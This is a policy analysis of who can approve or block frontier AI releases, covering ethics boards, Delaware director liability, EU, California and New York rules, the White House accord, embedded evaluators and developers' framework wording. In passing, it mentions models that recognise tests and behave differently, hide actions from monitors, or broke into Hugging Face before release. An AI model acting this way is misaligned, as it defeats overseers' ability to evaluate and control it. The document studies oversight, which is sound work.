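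Schuett, Reuel and Carlier suggest a compromise between advice and a veto, in which a company's directors could override the ethics board if they matched the majority by which it voted. Suppose an ethics board opposed a release by 8 votes to 4, as Axon's did with the drone. The directors would then need two-thirds of their own votes to go ahead, which on a board of seven means five. A bare majority of four could be enough only if the ethics board had been more closely divided. The directors would keep the final decision but could not leave it to the chief executive.

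Other design choices matter whether or not the decisions bind. A council that can meet only when the company calls it will be useless in an emergency. If the company can remove members because it dislikes their conclusions, the remaining members will have reason to avoid such conclusions. Like directors, members need sources of information besides management, such as employees, auditors or outside experts. Two official meetings a year, the number Axon's board had, would also be too few to follow a company that releases a major model every few months.

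Schuett, Reuel and Carlier offer a set of options for designing ethics boards, supported by reasoning and a few cases, but do not measure whether any design reduces harm. They treat ethics boards as an extra layer of defence that mostly supports or duplicates other work. They also warn that staff may assess risks less carefully if they assume the board will catch what they miss.

### Credibility without constraint

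Critics use the term "ethics washing" for ethical commitments that serve mainly as publicity. An advisory council seems well suited to this. The company can put respected names on its website, and customers and politicians may assume that those people approve of its products. If the company ignores their advice in private, it still benefits from their apparent approval. On this view, a weak council can be worse than none because it makes stronger controls look unnecessary.

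The best reply to the objection that companies use advisers for their reputations is that advisers can publicly withdraw their support. When nine well-known experts left Axon, their departure made national news, as that of nine unknown consultants would not have, and the project stopped within hours. The more a company advertises its advisers, the more their resignations can hurt it. Refusing to join a weak council also doesn't get an outside expert a seat on a stronger one, and it may leave the company with less criticism.

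This reply works only if the advisers learn of a plan in time and are free to talk about it. Axon announced its drone long before it could have built one, and Friedman thought building it would take at least a couple of years, so the company could easily pause. But an AI developer can announce and release a model on the same morning. If its advisers first hear of the model then, any resignations will come after the public has it.

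A developer that wants its council's advice to influence its decisions could show the council test results well before a launch and promise to reply to the advice in writing before the chief executive decides. It could also let members say publicly that they objected, as long as they leave out technical details that might help an attacker. The chief executive would still make the final decision, so a company cannot reject these measures by arguing that one person must remain responsible.

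## The case for law and outside reviewers

A company that promises its advisory council early test results and a written reply can later withdraw the promise. Oversight by stronger bodies can be weakened too. OpenAI's nonprofit can narrow its safety committee's remit after notifying California's Attorney General, and Anthropic has already loosened the safety policy that its directors would have to enforce. Some people conclude that oversight must rest on duties the company cannot repeal and reviewers it does not control.

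This view holds even if executives are honest. A company has the most reason to weaken its safety committee when the committee is about to refuse a launch that investors expect. The chief executive may sincerely believe the committee has become too cautious, and the directors who could protect it may agree. A statute would still bind the company if they had all changed their minds about the committee.

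A statute can also bind competitors. Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety rules both make exceptions for what rivals have already released. A statute that bound all developers would remove the main reason for such exceptions.

Outside reviewers matter because a rule does little good if only the company knows whether it has complied. But if the company chooses the reviewer, pays her, can dismiss her, and decides what she may read and publish, she is hardly more independent than the company's own staff.

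### The case against outsiders

Outsiders know less about a model than its developers do, and they usually learn of changes later. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that traditional regulators and standards bodies are unlikely to adapt fast enough. He points out that many rules used thresholds that missed "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from further training after the main training run. The people who wrote the thresholds had not anticipated these models, which were plainly among the most capable. Developers also adjust their models almost weekly, so a regulator may approve one version and find customers using another.

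Rules can also turn into paperwork. An official who cannot judge a hacking test may check only that the company filed a report on it. Staff then learn to write reports that satisfy the official, and skilled testers lose time to forms.

Large developers can absorb this cost more easily than small ones. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models during training. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, warning that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. Kimura also accepted that increasingly advanced models may need these safeguards.

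These are good objections to detailed rules that take years to change. They are weaker objections to outside review, because a reviewer who works on site can learn about a model as it develops. Companies also cause much of outsiders' ignorance by limiting their access.

Ball also favours outside oversight, through private bodies that government would authorise and supervise. These bodies would certify developers who volunteer, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. Several bodies could compete, so one body's mistake would not bind the whole industry. But a developer could choose the most lenient certifier, a danger Ball tries to guard against, and a reckless developer could decline to join.

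### What Delaware law asks of directors

Delaware law already lets shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to supervise it. Lawyers call this a Caremark claim, after a 1996 case. Directors are liable if they made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious problems to the board, or if they had such a system and consciously ignored its warnings. Fontenot, Broder and colleagues (2026) write in *Corporate Governance 2026* that directors of AI developers are not normally personally liable unless they take part in the wrongdoing or "completely neglect their supervisory duties".

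Both kinds of claim require bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were not doing their job. Even gross carelessness is not enough. The judge in the original case said the claim was possibly the hardest in corporation law for a plaintiff to win, and courts dismiss most such claims before trial.

*Marchand v. Barnhill*, a 2019 Delaware Supreme Court case, was an exception. Listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream had killed three people. Shareholders alleged that the board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety and did not require managers to report contamination. Managers had received alarming test results that never reached the directors. The company complied with some food regulations, but the court held that this did not show that the board had tried to monitor what the court called a "mission critical" risk, and it allowed the case to proceed.

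A lower Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the directors relied on whatever management chose to tell them and treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem. The court let the claim against the directors proceed. The parties then settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, so the directors never faced a trial on whether they had acted in bad faith.

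No Delaware court appears to have decided a Caremark claim about a frontier AI model. Fontenot and colleagues list lawsuits and government actions against AI developers, but these concern matters such as copyright, misleading statements, biased hiring systems and defective products. A plaintiff could argue that dangerous capabilities are as central to a company that sells only AI models as food safety is to an ice cream maker. The company's safety framework, with its warnings of mass casualties, would be useful evidence.

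Such a plaintiff would still face two difficulties. Delaware courts are more willing to hold directors responsible for ignoring breaches of law than for misjudging business risks, and until recently few laws dealt with frontier models. Shareholders also need internal records to show what a board failed to discuss, but since Delaware amended its law in 2025, they can usually inspect only formal records such as minutes and board papers.

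The Caremark cases give a board a strong reason to create a safety committee and receive regular reports, but much less reason to let the committee stop a launch. If Halden AI's safety committee met monthly, read the test results and approved every model, shareholders could hardly claim that the board had no system for monitoring safety, so they would have to show that the directors knowingly ignored a warning.

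### Four sets of rules for frontier developers

Newer rules apply directly to AI developers. They can require a company to have a governance body, to describe the one it has, or to give that body the power to block a release. These requirements have very different effects.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is a recognised way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Commitment 8 of its Safety and Security chapter covers responsibility for "systemic" risks, roughly those large enough to affect society as a whole. It has three parts:

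- Measure 8.1 requires the company to assign responsibility for overseeing these risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance. A large developer can meet the oversight requirement by assigning it to a board committee or another suitable independent body.
- Measure 8.2 requires the company to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.
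- Measure 8.3 requires it to promote a healthy risk culture, for instance by letting staff raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

Commitment 8 therefore comes close to requiring a governance body. Gomez and colleagues note that the company must report assurance results to the board or an equivalent body, but the company does not have to let the overseeing body refuse a release. Under Commitment 4, the company agrees not to proceed if it finds the risks unacceptable, but it decides who makes that judgement.

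California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. Under section 22757.12(a)(9), the framework must describe the company's "internal governance practices" for carrying it out. A company could satisfy this with a board committee, a group of managers or a single executive. Paragraph 4 requires the framework to describe how the company reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally, but does not specify who makes that decision.

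Two other duties in SB 53 could give directors more influence. According to Fontenot and colleagues, a large developer must share whistleblowers' reports and its responses with officers and directors every three months, so some bad news should reach the board even if management would rather not share it. The developer must also comply with the framework it publishes. If Halden's framework says its safety committee must consent to every public release, a launch without that consent breaks state law, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

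But SB 53 lets Halden rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. The company also has an incentive to describe its committee vaguely, because a specific promise is easier to break.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law, including the duty to describe internal governance. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped this prohibition.

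| Rules | Must the company have a governance body? | Must it describe its governance? | Must a body have blocking power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Commitment 8 | Nearly: somebody independent of daily management must oversee the risks | Yes, in the framework it sends to the EU's AI Office | No |
| California's SB 53 | No | Yes, publicly | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Yes, publicly | No |

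The same distinction applies to Illinois's SB 315. Requiring a company to publish a framework, or even to hire an auditor, would leave the release decision with the company unless the law also required someone else's consent to the launch.

Enforcement has barely begun. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties under it. His November suit against OpenAI concerns an alleged loss of control over its models, not the design of its committees. There appears to be no public case of a penalty under any of these rules for a weak governance body.

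Even without penalties, the new laws could make Caremark claims easier to bring. A board that knew its company was violating its published framework would be ignoring a breach of law, which Delaware courts treat more seriously than a bad business judgement.

### The White House accord

President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Amazon's founder and Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

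IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* describes four layers of control. Each company would monitor its models during training and deployment, and an internal team would check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator would assess these controls. An independent board committee would receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

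This is close to the Three Lines model, with an outside auditor added. The reported terms do not give the committee the right to refuse a release, although its task of ensuring that problems are fixed seems to go beyond advice. A company could meet these terms with a committee that reads an auditor's report after the model is on sale.

The companies also choose their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord neither creates a government-appointed auditor nor sets a single testing method. Letting companies choose could reward auditors who ask few questions. In Federal News Network's commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues that the accord needs rules for his profession, partly to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Such rules would help his business, but the problem he describes is familiar wherever companies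 pay for their own inspections.

By early December the accord had gained some deadlines. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in October that the task force had adopted a charter, and on 3 December the task force met the companies that had signed the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

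The auditors may therefore start work before the standards exist and before the committee that should receive their reports has met. The delay matters less for the companies that already have suitable committees and auditors. But because the wording about the committee is softer, a company could miss that date without breaking its commitment.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to test a model mainly just before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late to catch the most serious risks. A model might cause harm during internal use, and much of the danger depends on company procedures that a test of the model does not examine, such as monitoring, which may not cover every system that uses the model. A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave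 differently. Apollo has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells evaluations, but the argument is supported by the fact that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face well before any public release.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators permanent access similar to that of Anthropic's employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic began first, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started receiving this access. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess.

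The details of the agreement determine how independent the team can be. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing the redacted material.

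Anthropic is developing three levels of access, and most of its evaluators have much less freedom than METR:

| Level | What the evaluator can examine | What it can publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow questions set in advance | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio, on biological and chemical weapons |
| Second | More internal information | Its findings, subject to redactions it can challenge | None named |
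| Third | Roughly what employees who assess risk can see | Much the same as at the second level | METR |

The right to publish was hard to win. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. The two companies also choose their reviewers. The right to publish makes METR better protected than an ordinary contractor, but METR still depends on an invitation that Anthropic had no legal duty to issue.

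Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some problems unexamined. His concern is a reason to add reviewers, and to treat a clean report from this team as covering only what it had time to check.

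On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the programme falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible because those commitments are less demanding than Altman's promise. He hopes this first phase will lead to fuller access.

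The evaluators at both companies assess and report, and the published accounts don't describe any power to stop a launch. They can still influence a launch if they tell directors about a problem beforehand, or if executives expect an embarrassing report.

### A standards body run by the industry

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also want a common set of rules. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight but then began planning a body of their own.

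SAFA would support outside tests before release, set rules for reporting incidents, turn developers' past promises into specific requirements and accredit auditors, according to the plans described in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李, 2026), an account of The Information's reporting. Accreditation could address lenient auditing, a problem the White House accord leaves open. The planners had not settled whether SAFA would test models itself, or how it would divide the work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's testing centre.

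Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine its members and bar them from the business. It can do so because the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, and because a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. SAFA would at first have neither compulsory membership nor a government overseer. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the three companies plan to launch it without government oversight.

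A developer that disliked SAFA's rules could therefore stay out or leave. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Meta is not expected to be among the first companies assessed and that Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. Other critics worry that SAFA's founders could write standards that shut out competitors, especially developers who publish their models' weights.

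The founders hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and no launch had been reported by early December. Even if it starts on time, it could block a release only if its members had agreed by contract to wait for its approval. None of the reported plans includes such an agreement.

### Outsiders who can block a release

Public authorities have more power than these private reviewers, though mostly after a model is available. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A developer that follows the Code must send the EU's AI Office a report on a new model but need not wait for approval. In the United States, a state attorney general can ask a court to stop unlawful conduct, and California's attorney general can also enforce the state's memorandum with OpenAI.

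The federal government may already have informal influence over releases. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a proposed licensing law would in effect formalise the Trump administration's "current approach", which implies that developers already seek approval, but it does not identify a law that requires them to. A company might still hesitate to defy an administration that can investigate it or cancel its contracts, but that pressure can end when policy changes.

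Three proposals in Congress would give the government explicit power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is less prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on independent organisations to check the models.

The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and public deployment. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. California officials have also proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI companies, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

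None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would begin almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If major models keep appearing about every 110 days, roughly five more would be released before the government's evaluators had their full powers.

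## What developers' public documents reveal about authority

Until a law of this kind takes effect, the authority to hold back a model stays mostly inside the companies, and outsiders have to use each company's published documents to work out who has it. They have some reason to take these documents seriously, since California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. But a company can write a long framework without identifying anyone who can refuse a launch. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies they studied used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and that it was unclear who made the final decision or had a veto.

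### How to read the wording

The verb usually reveals most about a body's power. In the table, X is any governance body or officer.

| Wording | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "X approves the release" or "only after X finds the risk acceptable" | The release needs X's consent | Who can overrule or replace X |
| "X decides" | X controls the outcome | Whether X must hear anyone else first |
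| "X may require changes" | X can impose conditions | Whether the launch waits while X considers them |
| "X reviews" | X sees the material | What happens if X objects |
| "X is briefed" or "presented to X" | X receives information | Whether X receives it before the decision |
| "X advises" or "X recommends" | Somebody else decides | Whether that person must reply |
| "X provides oversight" | Very little | Whether X can change anything |

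Suppose Halden AI writes that "the safety committee reviews every major release." That would be true whether the committee must consent to each launch, reads a report and sends comments, or reads the report a month after the model goes on sale. If Halden instead wrote that it releases no major model until the committee has approved it, only the first arrangement would make the statement true.

"Oversight" is the least informative word in the table because companies use it for bodies with very different powers. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had set up its Safety Advisory Group to provide "structured oversight and decision making". But under the Preparedness Framework, published two months later, the company's leadership can reject that group's recommendations. In the same framework, OpenAI also uses "oversight" for the board's Safety and Security Committee,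 which can now halt a release.

The word "may" can give a body power or take it away, depending on who has the choice. "The committee may require further tests" leaves the choice to the committee, but "decisions may be reviewed by the committee" apparently lets someone else choose whether the committee sees a decision.

Passive verbs cause a similar problem. "The model may be approved" shows that approval exists but not who gives it. Readers also need to know whether the people named can delegate the decision and what the body approves, since approving a risk assessment does not always mean approving a launch.

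### OpenAI's framework and its November post

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules, on 28 May 2026. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that its Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so readers need to read the two documents together.

Under a firm rule in the newer framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model if the risk that remains after safeguards is too high, unless further safeguards reduce it enough. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved for continued development and internal use" and may be deployed. OpenAI does not say who judges the risk or gives the approval. It must document why the risk is acceptable, taking account of recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and outside experts, but only "as available and appropriate".

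For more detail on who decides, OpenAI's newer framework refers readers to an appendix of the older Preparedness Framework, under which the chief executive or a designee makes the decision. But the newer framework covers large-scale manipulation of people, which the Preparedness Framework does not track. It also applies to incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's. If a model posed a risk that only the newer framework covers, an outsider would have to assume that the older decision procedure still applied.

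The rules for changing OpenAI's newer framework are just as unclear about approval. Under the section titled "Update and approval process", the Safety Advisory Group, five named officers and executive leadership can all propose a change, and the legal department runs the process. Material updates "will be presented to" the Safety and Security Committee and the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited "for oversight", but nobody is assigned to approve changes.

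The committee might still have to approve such updates under its unpublished contract with the corporation, but the framework's wording would also allow management to adopt a change before presenting it to the committee. OpenAI promises to publish material changes within 30 days, as SB 53 requires. This helps outsiders notice a weaker rule but gives the committee no chance to prevent it. A clause stating that no material update takes effect until the committee approves it could remove the doubt.

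The directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides OpenAI's most capable general-purpose models in the European Union, also "exercise systemic risk oversight" there. This may satisfy the Code's requirement to assign oversight to a suitable body. Directors can normally stop their own company from selling a product, so they may have more power over a European launch than the word "oversight" suggests. OpenAI does not list the directors in the framework or explain what happens if they object to a model that the American company wants to release everywhere.

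OpenAI's framework covers internal deployment only "in some cases", and only for risks that arise when a model gets around the controls on it. A model that hid its actions from OpenAI's monitors could be covered, but an employee who misused an unreleased model to plan an attack probably would not be. OpenAI has other protections against misuse by its staff, including screening and monitoring, but these security measures do not give a governance body a say over internal use.

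OpenAI's post of 18 November 2026 is broader but less definite. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it is released to customers. The post does not name the reviewer, and the sentence that mentions the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee does not require either body to be involved.

OpenAI's decisions may also be reviewed "with" the advisory group rather than "by" it, which could mean an informal discussion as easily as a formal check. A more favourable reading is that the committee may supervise training and internal use as well as public releases, since the sentence follows a description of all three stages. OpenAI may also have written "may be" because small updates do not need the committee's attention. Listing the decisions that always go to the committee would have removed the doubt.

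### Six other developers

Other developers' documents are no easier to interpret. The table below compares the wording of six of them. The first row comes from version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which the company published on 17 April and still listed as its latest in July. The other rows come from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which quotes twelve companies' policies.

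"Silent" means that a passage about decisions does not answer the question. "Open" means that the passage is about something else and settles nothing.

| Developer | Who acts | Members' positions | Their decision | Board of directors | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | "Appropriate governance function" | Silent | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable, before release | Silent | Some high-risk uses |
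| Microsoft | Executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Silent on exact titles | Whether to deploy | Silent | Silent |
| Meta | "A leadership team" | Silent | Whether to approve release or require more work | Silent | Silent |
| G42 | Frontier AI Governance Board | Chief responsible AI officer, head of responsible AI, head of technology risk, general counsel | Reviews safety work; silent on who approves a release | Silent | Oversees "all frontier model operations"; silent on internal use as such |
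| Amazon | Development team | Open | Applies safeguards when a model crosses a danger threshold; approval open | Open | Open |
| xAI | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |

The entries for Amazon and xAI should not count against them, because they come from passages about capability thresholds, and METR finds accountability measures in both companies' policies. The Amazon passage shows why readers should separate safety work from authority. The development team has to apply safeguards to a dangerous model, but that requirement does not establish who may launch the model or who checks that the safeguards work. In its passage, xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", which leaves it free not to use them.

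#### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has the strongest release rule of the six, but the rule does not identify who applies it. Once a model reaches one of the company's capability thresholds, the company can release it publicly "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable", which gives that function an approval right. For low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, the function can accept the risk without the usual full assessment of dangerous capabilities.

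The company's earlier wording was slightly more specific. In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that a "corporate governance body" would review a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and that general release would follow only if the body approved it. The newer term, "function", could mean a committee, a department or one officer. The change may make no difference in practice, but it leaves outsiders with less information about who approves a release.

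Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that "approves model releases". This may well be the governance function in the framework, but Google does not say so or publish the forum's members. If they are all managers, the forum is a management committee that can block releases. It is not known whether senior executives can overrule it.

Google also has a separate group, the AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. According to Google, the council gives the board and management "perspectives and recommendations" on long-term opportunities and risks. It is an advisory body, even though some of its members have far more authority in their other roles. Someone who knew only who sat on the two groups might easily guess that the council, rather than the other group, approved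 releases.

Google DeepMind is also the only one of the six whose wording clearly requires approval for some internal deployments. The rule covers high-risk uses of models that could greatly speed up AI research or undermine human control. It does not cover the risk of employees misusing a model to build weapons or attack computer systems. Google DeepMind argues that existing controls, such as background checks and access limits, are enough for that risk. Because the company gives its reason, readers can challenge the exclusion, which is harder when a company does not mention internal use.

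The framework's section on governance structure is only three sentences long. The company writes that it has clearly allocated responsibilities "across all levels of the organization" and has procedures for passing problems upward, but it does not specify who is responsible for what. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the section thin and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement. The criticism is fair because the "appropriate corporate governance bodies" that Stelling and colleagues could not classify still review new versions of the framework, and the company still does not name them.

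#### Microsoft, Meta and G42

Microsoft's executive officers or their delegates make "the final decision" on deploying a model, but the company's wording doesn't specify how senior a delegate must be. Staff must first show the officers that they have reduced the model's risk to low or medium, that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the company can deploy it securely. The officers or their delegates must also judge whether staff made a good-faith effort to find out what the model can do. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* is even less specific, referring to a "central pre-release oversight process".

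In the version of Meta's framework that METR quotes, the leadership team could ask for more tests or information, require more safeguards, or approve the release. The framework did not list permanent refusal as an option, although the team could hold a model back for as long as it kept asking for more work. Meta also promised elsewhere in the framework to stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not reduce the risk.

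Both companies have since updated their frameworks. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) has sections on the deployment decision and on "oversight and reporting channels". Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* adds loss of control to the cyber, chemical and biological risks covered in the earlier version. Meta calls the new framework "significantly updated and more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The wording in the table is therefore good evidence of who decided in 2025 but weaker evidence of who decides now.

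Unlike Google DeepMind, G42 identifies the positions on its Frontier AI Governance Board but gives the board no clear power over releases. The board's four managers check whether G42's most capable models comply with the framework, investigate possible breaches, plan how to deal with them and propose changes to the rules. They refer serious breaches to the Executive Leadership Committee, which suggests that senior executives decide what to do about a breach, though the managers might be able to stop a launch under some other rule.

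#### Clearer wording elsewhere

Some smaller developers are much clearer, which shows that vagueness is avoidable. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI to businesses, states that its chief executive has delegated to the chief scientist final authority over whether products are safe enough for customers. A reader can see who decides and where the authority comes from, though this may be a poor arrangement for anyone who wants independent oversight.

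Naver, a South Korean technology company, gives the final decision on AI risks to its board or the board's risk management committee. However, a working group of staff chooses which issues to raise with the directors, so the directors decide only on the risks the group brings to them. Magic, an American developer of coding models, requires staff to tell its directors immediately if a model exceeds certain performance thresholds, and to report to them every three months. The quoted wording entitles Magic's directors to this information but does not give them the right to stop a release.

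### How outside raters score governance

Several groups rate or compare these documents by different standards, so their results can look contradictory. METR checks whether a policy contains any accountability measures and finds them in all twelve companies' policies. Stelling and colleagues compare each company with a demanding standard, and the median company scores only 20% for governance.

METR counts a wide range of measures as accountability, including internal reviews, outside checks and public disclosure, so Cohere's delegation to one scientist and Naver's final decision by the board both qualify. METR's comparison is most useful for its quotations, which let readers compare the companies' wording. METR also finds conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve policies and for halting development in eight, but such a condition does not establish who decides that it has been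 met.

The rating by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, is more detailed. They used 65 weighted criteria that draw on practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each company and criterion, they recorded a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, making 780 judgements in all. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%.

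The governance criteria cover six areas: decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. Anthropic, for example, scored 75% on having a dedicated executive risk officer. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail, and the other eight companies scored zero. G42's score presumably reflects its chief responsible AI officer, who sits on its Frontier AI Governance Board. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

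Scores on this criterion measure how closely a company's published description matches the role the raters were looking for, so G42's 25% does not mean that its officer has a quarter of the power needed to stop a model. Anthropic scored 75%, but a well-described officer, especially one who is also a co-founder, may still be too close to the chief executive to challenge him.

Stelling and colleagues also calculate a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best-scoring company on each criterion. Suppose there were two criteria with equal weight. Company A scores 80% for its risk officer and nothing for audit, and Company B scores nothing for its risk officer and 60% for audit. Their totals are 40% and 30%, but the peer ceiling is 70%. The raters' choice of weights affects these totals and can change the ranking. If the risk officer counted twice as much as audit,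 A's total would rise to about 53% and B's would fall to 20%, without either company changing its documents.

For governance, the real peer ceiling is 75%, 55 percentage points above the median. For the other three parts of the rating, the gap is between 22 and 33 points. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while some methods of analysing AI risk still have to be invented. If so, companies could improve their governance text quickly, and they can't easily blame a low governance score on immature science.

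The raters' standard is open to dispute. It follows a framework proposed in 2025 by Siméon Campos and others. Campos also co-wrote the study, so he and his colleagues were partly measuring companies against their own proposal. A critic could accept every score and still argue that an AI developer does not need the same structure as an airline or a bank. The published reasons for each score make this easier to argue, because a critic can reject one criterion without rejecting the whole study.

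The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes a broader rating called the AI Safety Index. Stelling and colleagues describe it as using 33 indicators across six domains and covering many practices outside the published frameworks. The index can therefore include evidence that a framework lacks, but its overall grade is less useful for judging whether a particular committee can stop a release, because a company could raise that grade by improving in another domain while its committee remained purely advisory.

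### Why a good score may not mean a strong body

A rating based on published text measures what a company discloses. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not match practice, and that they score whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is. The rating can therefore be higher or lower than a company's actual practice warrants.

A rating based only on a framework's text can miss real authority. Anyone who scored only OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would miss the safety committee's power to halt releases, which is in the memorandum with California's Attorney General. Google DeepMind's framework is similarly incomplete without Google's brief description of the Launch Review forum.

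A detailed promise can make a company look more constrained than it is. A rater who read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in August 2026 could not have predicted that the company would classify Astra as Critical without the expected update. Companies can also improve their scores by describing a committee in more detail, without giving it more power or better information.

Disclosure is still useful despite these limits. A precise promise lets employees recognise a breach, and raters who penalise vagueness counteract the incentive that SB 53 gives companies to write vaguely. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks may be better at helping companies improve their own risk management than at helping outsiders hold them to account.

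### Documents that would settle the matter

Companies already have documents that would answer most of these questions. For a committee of directors, the essential document is the resolution or charter that creates it. The useful clauses set out which decisions need the committee's consent, how many members must agree, what happens if they do not reply and who can change the rules. At OpenAI, the relevant documents are the board's written consent of September 2024 and the contract containing the approval right.

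OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of the Safety and Security Framework it maintains under the European Code. The EU's AI Office is entitled to the full text, which may identify the person who approves a release. Publishing the relevant page would reveal little that could help an attacker.

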